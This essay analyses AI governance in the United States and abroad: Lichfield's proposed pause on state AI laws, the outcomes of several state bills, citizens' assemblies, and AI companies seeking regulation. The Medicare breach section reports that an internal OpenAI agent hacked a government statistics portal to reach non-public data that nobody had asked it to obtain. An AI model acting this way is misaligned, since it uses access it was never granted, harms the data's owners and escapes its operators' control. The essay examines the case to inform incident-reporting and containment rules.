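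But American governments do both. Since 1966, federal law has set safety standards for new cars. These now cover seat belts, airbags and brakes, and the regulator can order a recall. States leave brake design to the federal government because a state generally can't impose a different standard on a feature that a federal standard already covers. Under Lichfield's pause, states would not have regulated AI design even though Congress had no comparable rules, so there might have been no AI-specific design rules at all. He hoped that state experiments would eventually improve federal law, but with state rules for developers paused, those experiments would have produced no evidence about such rules.

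The history of cars also weakens the case for relying on lawsuits. People could sue carmakers long before 1966, yet about 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads when Congress stepped in that year.

In *AI Federalism* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI looked at how the United States divided power over earlier technologies. He found that Congress overrode well-defined kinds of state law, and only after it had decided how it wanted to regulate the technology. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating fares and routes while also reducing federal regulation, but by then both levels of government had decades of experience with airlines, and states kept their laws on lost luggage and airport zoning.

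Bullock agrees with Lichfield that Washington would ideally take the lead on regulating the development of the most advanced models, which is largely a matter of interstate commerce. He would let Congress override state laws only on issues that federal law itself addresses. A federal law on transparency, for instance, could replace state transparency laws. This approach keeps Lichfield's useful distinction and avoids blocking state laws where there are no federal rules to replace them.

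### What became of the moratorium

The moratorium's backers renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the budget bill. In November 2025 Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out.

In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a law barring states from regulating AI development but letting them keep general laws, such as those against fraud. Its treatment of developers is close to what Lichfield had proposed in May 2025, though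 nothing suggests that he influenced it. Congress had not enacted such a law by early December 2026.

Of the three bills that Frazier cited and Lichfield discussed, one became law.

| Bill | What it would do, in Lichfield's account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Set up a regulator to certify AI models and applications on their plans for reducing risk | Stalled in the state senate |
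| Rhode Island SB 358 | Make developers liable in some cases for harm to people who don't use their systems | Held in committee in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Require developers to prevent "critical harm" through safety protocols and audits | Signed in December 2025 after the governor negotiated changes; due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

California passed a different developer rule, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects whistleblowers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then had the RAISE Act rewritten to follow SB 53 closely. Two similar laws are far from the maze that Frazier feared, although more states may pass their own. Bullock wrote in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect put no significant burden on developers. The case for a pause therefore looks weaker than it did when Lichfield wrote.

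### The Medicare breach

Lichfield's distinction works well for deepfakes, because someone decides to make one, but less well when an agent does harm that nobody asked for. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

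A rule against using AI for hacking would not obviously apply, since the assignment was lawful. Existing criminal law is also hard to apply. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that agents are "a poor fit" for the offense of unauthorized access. An agent cannot legally hold an intention, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the company that deployed it. OpenAI said its models took "actions we did not intend". Chilson's reassurance, which Lichfield quoted, was about companies that deliberately design an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm.

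A negligence claim doesn't require intent and might succeed. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. But courts award damages for losses, and the losses here seem small. The victim also has to know what happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, 83 days after the breach. Without that email, the agency might never have known whom to sue.

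The most useful rules for such a case would make companies contain agents during tests, monitor them and report escapes promptly. Those are mainly developer rules, the kind Lichfield would have let Congress pause. Lawmakers could regulate OpenAI as a user of its own agent, but then almost any rule about testing could count as a use rule, and there would be little difference between developer rules and use rules.

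Two of the bills he thought too burdensome addressed parts of this problem. The Rhode Island bill concerned harm to people who were not using the AI, as Services Australia was not. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, including some in which a model acted without a user's request. The Medicare breach might not have qualified, because the incident had to show an increased risk of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Neither bill would have fully addressed Australia's problem, but both came closer than a ban on deepfakes does.

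The case also complicates the choice between federal and state law. Australia can punish a foreign company after a breach, but California is better placed to inspect how OpenAI tests its agents. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that even companies from a friendly country can now intrude on an ally without anyone having decided to.

State capacity also mattered, because a legal deadline for reporting would not help much if nobody read the reports. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's security team did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after it arrived.

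In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review recommended that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time and draw up options for a "failure to prevent" offense. The government also plans to set up a dedicated regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

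British bribery law already has an offense like this. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors don't have to prove that its directors intended anything. A similar law for AI agents would specify the harm and let each company work out how to prevent it, much as Schaake and Lichfield recommend. It would also be a rule for developers when the company was testing its own model.

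## How much say should the public have, compared with experts and companies?

Gideon Lichfield favors principles-based laws, such as one requiring AI companies to have adequate safeguards. Under such a law, an agency of unelected experts would decide what counts as adequate. This is awkward for him, because he thinks experts who are remote from the public have already damaged democracy.

He takes that view from Sophia Rosenfeld's book *Democracy and Truth*. He told Lux Capital's hosts in 2025 that a democracy needs both experts, who try to make the best-informed decision, and politicians, who try to work out what people want and turn it into policy. A populist backlash followed, he said, once experts seemed remote and politicians, especially progressive ones, seemed to side with them.

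AI policy could easily repeat this. Engineers can estimate how often a model will give dangerous advice, but they have no special authority on how much danger people should accept in return for a better medical assistant. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* makes a similar distinction, arguing that experts can tell us what is possible and that the public can work out what is desirable by deliberating. In *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, the philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) criticizes a tendency to deny that these questions are political and take a "technocratic shortcut". An agency with more latitude would settle more of these political questions by itself.

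### What a citizens' assembly does

Lichfield's remedy is the citizens' assembly. Organizers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then hold a second lottery among those who reply, so that the final group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Members spend several weekends hearing from experts and campaigners. They discuss the question in small groups with a facilitator, then vote on recommendations.

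He likes this format because it pushes people toward consensus, whereas parliaments set them against each other. Members also learn how difficult the decision is. He told Lux Capital's hosts that passing that understanding on to everyone else is "the tricky part". He suggested to Templeton World Charity Foundation's interviewer that recordings of the sessions and interviews with members could build public trust.

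Lichfield gives assemblies a limited role. Each would have new members, take up a very specific question, and advise an elected, full-time legislature. He doesn't expect assemblies to replace parliaments, though some advocates want them to.

Lichfield hasn't spelled out how the assembly would guide the agency's decisions. The assembly advises the legislature, but the extra power goes to the agency, which may have to act within weeks of an incident. The assembly could settle a general question in advance, such as how much evidence of danger should justify blocking a model's release, and the agency would then apply the answer to each case.

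In his 2026 interview with That Business of Meaning, he listed what an assembly needs in order to take hold:

- a difficult problem that everyone agrees politicians are failing to solve
- politicians who agree to take notice of the process
- a public that knows about the process and why it is better than the usual ones
- a consensus that politicians then adopt

He said all of these are necessary. The last comes partly from past success, so a country's first assembly is the hardest to get right.

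### What happened in Ireland

Lichfield's main example is Ireland, where he said a citizens' assembly had settled divisive questions such as abortion and gay marriage. He called the assembly "almost a branch of government" that convenes every year. He is broadly right, but he treats two separate bodies as one and makes the institution sound more permanent than it is.

| Body | Members | Question | What voters did |
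|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Convention, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Same-sex marriage; 79% of members voted in favor | 62% approved it in May 2015 |
| Citizens' Assembly, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Abortion; 64% of members favored allowing it without restriction as to reasons | 66% voted to lift the constitutional ban in May 2018 |
| Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality, 2020–21 | 99 citizens and a chair | The constitution's wording on the family and care, among other things | 68% and 74% rejected two amendments in March 2024 |

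One-third of the members of the body that considered same-sex marriage were politicians, which may have helped because they could defend its recommendation in parliament. Both bodies only made recommendations, and voters decided in referendums, which Ireland must hold to change its constitution. The reforms therefore had a source of legitimacy that an ordinary law based on an assembly's advice would lack. Parliament sets up each assembly separately, and none met in 2019 or 2024.

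Lichfield's account leaves out the 2024 defeats, which are the most useful part of the record. The assembly had wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, both at home and in the wider community. The government's amendment committed the state only to "strive" to support care within families. Some opponents thought this too weak, and others disliked the vague wording of the amendment on families. The assembly's own text might have passed, but the episode shows that politicians can weaken a recommendation and still present it as the result of public deliberation. The wider public may also not share an assembly's consensus.

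Ireland's successes were slow, too. The assembly began its sessions on abortion in November 2016, and voters changed the constitution 18 months later. That was quick for an issue the country had argued over for decades, but an AI model can go out of date in less time.

### Small experiments in America

Lichfield's American cases are less encouraging. In August 2023, Starts With Us and the Convergence Center for Policy Resolution brought Tennesseans together to discuss guns, according to Starts With Us' *Citizen Solutions* (2024). The 11 participants ranged from a firearms instructor who was a combat veteran to a teacher who had lost several students to shootings. The pro-gun side would not consider gun-control legislation, Lichfield said, but the group agreed on measures such as better education about gun safety. Eight specialists then checked whether the proposals were feasible, according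 to the Convergence Center.

The group presented five proposals at the state capitol in January 2024 and asked for a bipartisan committee to consider them. The organizers invited all 132 state legislators to hear the finished proposals, according to Starts With Us' *Jan. 9 Solutions Reveal Press Release* (2024), but the invitation did not commit them to act. In Lichfield's account, the organizers had laid little groundwork with legislators, and one proposal was "half adopted". The group's eleven members, however varied, were also too few to represent a state.

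After the protests over the killing of George Floyd in 2020, Seattle agreed to let residents, particularly in communities of color, help decide how to spend about $27 million, well under 1 percent of the city's annual budget. Lichfield reported "mixed feelings" about the results. When Lux Capital's Laurence Pevsner objected that such processes attract volunteers with unusually strong views, Lichfield agreed, saying that public meetings have always favored "people with time on their hands".

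A lottery reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can decline the invitation. Those who accept may be more interested in politics, or more trusting of government, than neighbors of the same age and education. Lichfield thinks a determined group could subvert an assembly too. Whoever picks the question, the experts and the facilitators has a lot of influence over the answer.

His most frequent complaint is that politicians ignore the results. One mayor may welcome an assembly and the next may have no interest. Even leaders who make promises may not fully keep them. President Macron said he would pass on the recommendations of France's 2019 climate assembly "without filter". France adopted more than half of 100 recommendations, according to Atmos' *Can Citizens’ Assemblies Heal America’s Broken Democracy?*. That is a large effect for an advisory body, but many people criticized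 the government because it had promised more. One remedy, from an Ash Center proposal, is to write regular public deliberation into city charters so that it doesn't depend on who is mayor.

Lichfield has lately become more hopeful. He counted one or two deliberative processes a year in American cities between 2019 and 2024, and about half a dozen in 2026, on subjects such as housing in Akron, Ohio. He said nobody yet knew whether they would make a difference. There was already some evidence from Fort Collins, Colorado, one of his examples, where voters had backed an assembly's recommendations for the site of a former stadium.

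### Gathering opinions with software

Assemblies involve few people, so Lichfield is also interested in software that can collect opinions from many. Taiwan has used Polis, a platform on which people post short statements and vote on one another's. The software groups users who vote alike and highlights statements that win support across the groups, which gives people a reason to write statements their opponents can accept. Taiwan consulted the public this way in 2015 on how to regulate Uber and put some of the recommendations into policy, according to City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*. Lichfield cautions that only a small, internet-savvy share of the population takes part. OECD's *What can governments do?* recommends in-person or low-tech alternatives for this reason.

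His other example is Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer who ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno used AI to collect opinions from social media and the web, wrote a platform based on them, invited comments and used AI again to sort the replies. Lichfield recalled that Anno came fifth among about 51 candidates. According to *Team Mirai and Democracy* (Schneier, 2026), there were 56 candidates and Anno won more than 150,000 votes.

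Anno's new party, Team Mirai, has since gone much further, winning nearly four million votes and 11 seats in the lower house in Japan's February 2026 election. Schneier writes that voters had sent its AI policy app more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. The larger parties promised to cut the sales tax, but Team Mirai's program kept the tax and proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. So the party did not simply repeat whatever was popular, though the figures can't show how much the suggestions changed its positions.

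People who send suggestions to a party's app are not a representative sample of the country. This matters less for a party, because voters can reject its program, than for an agency that treats online comments as public opinion. Lichfield cites as a warning the American consultation on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. He remembered it drawing 12 or 14 million comments, mostly from bots. The 2017 consultation actually drew about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments.

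AI can help officials filter out such fakes, as Lichfield hopes, but it also makes them cheaper and more convincing. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) warns that political groups already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, gather signatures and persuade voters. A lottery has a clear advantage here because the people it selects must attend in person, so a company can't easily fake them the way it can fake huge numbers of commenters.

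### Citizens' panels on AI

In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, chose 60 residents by lottery to discuss AI. They met over three weekends and delivered nine messages to the government. But EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the panel first met, so the panel came too late to influence Europe's main decision on AI.

Taiwan consulted the public on a narrower question and got further. Scammers were using AI to fake celebrity endorsements in online advertisements. In March 2024 the digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly selected phone numbers and chose about 450 participants from those who volunteered. They deliberated online in groups of about ten, moderated by software, and supported making platforms check who was paying for advertisements. That July parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to do so.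 The ministry may have wanted such a rule anyway, but the case nearly meets Lichfield's conditions: almost everyone recognized the problem, the ministry was ready to act, and the result became law.

California tried something larger and less structured in May 2026, when it opened Engaged California, an online program it had first used after the Los Angeles fires, to every resident who wanted to comment on AI. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reported in October that the state had asked mainly about jobs and the economy, and that the ideas with the strongest support were holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. It gave no number of participants. The state said the results would "help guide policy decisions" and add to a framework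 that now includes SB 813, the bill on certifying AI auditors that had earlier stalled in the state senate.

A month later, state agencies and independent experts recommended mandatory independent oversight, emergency powers to shut down dangerous models and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The recommendations are compatible with what residents wanted, but nothing in these accounts shows that residents changed them. Having the public set priorities and experts propose specific powers, as happened here, is reasonable if someone later asks the public whether those powers are the right ones.

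Kevin Frazier, whose case against state AI laws Lichfield partly accepted in 2025, has since taken an interest in citizens’ assemblies too. Frazier (2026) introduced an interview with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* by noting that demand for AI regulation had surged but that polls indicate only broadly what people would think of particular proposals. People who have spent several weekends on a proposal can give a more useful answer than a poll can.

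The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore would give the public much more power. Landemore (2026) argues in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that an assembly representing humanity's diversity, independent of both AI labs and national governments, should set the pace of the most advanced AI development. Its independence would protect the assembly from the people with most to gain from a particular answer. By Lichfield's standards, this independence is also the plan's main weakness, because no government would have committed to carrying out the assembly's decision.

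### When AI companies ask the public

Some companies have consulted the public themselves. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked possible model answers to questions involving contested values and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec and found that people mostly agreed with it. Where they didn't, the company drafted changes, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

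Anthropic had run a more ambitious experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans used Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it. About half of the constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model was about as capable as one trained on the company's version and showed less bias across nine social categories. Yet when Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March, it had taken only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

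These exercises show that ordinary people can contribute usefully to the rules for a model. They also support Lichfield's doubt, from his February 2025 essay, that consultation works unless companies are willing to listen, because in both cases the company chose the questions and decided which answers to use. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar objection to OpenAI's proposals for democratic input: the results bind nobody unless OpenAI decides that they should. Governments ignore public advice too, but voters can remove them.

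Farrell's broader criticism also applies partly to Lichfield. Farrell says real democracy consists of people struggling over power and resources, and that its achievement is to keep the struggle peaceful and sometimes fair. Lichfield defines democracy as shared problem solving. That definition suits a town deciding what to do with an old stadium, but it fits less well when one side of a dispute stands to lose billions of dollars.

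### Companies that ask for rules

Lichfield distrusts self-governance because he thinks companies will protect people only while it suits them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay published by the California Law Review, makes the same argument about voluntary principles, which "persist until they become inconvenient". Its example is OpenAI, which said for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalized ads in January 2026. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) say that the founders of both companies set out to be more responsible than Google and Meta, but that market incentives changed them.

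In 2026, however, some AI executives asked governments to constrain them. Amodei wrote that requiring companies to disclose their safety practices had been right while the risks were unclear, but that it was now time for "more serious and binding regulation". His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his call for a slowdown in September, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026).

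The companies have a reasonable case. One that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, while a law can slow all of them together. They also know things about their models that legislators don't. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says the company has acted in support of regulation by helping to pass New York's RAISE Act, one of the three bills that Lichfield had agreed would burden the industry. Amodei ended up asking for more regulation of developers than Lichfield had wanted states to impose.

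David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Other critics doubt that the support will last. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation" and argues that their position changed when power shifted.

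Critics could make more specific objections to Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16 after the company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The draft would not have required the evaluators who test models to have a license. The government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

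Making the government go to court has some merit, since an administration could otherwise block a company's model for political reasons. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a technology whose dangers may become clear only after release, and Anthropic would benefit directly from that standard. How much proof to require is the kind of specific question, partly technical and partly about values, that Lichfield would give to a citizens' assembly.

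Lichfield does not appear to have commented on the executives' appeals or the draft bill. Companies in every industry offer legislators draft laws, and Anthropic's expertise is a good reason to read one. Secrecy is harder to defend, because most of the people the bill would affect had no chance to object until Politico published it.
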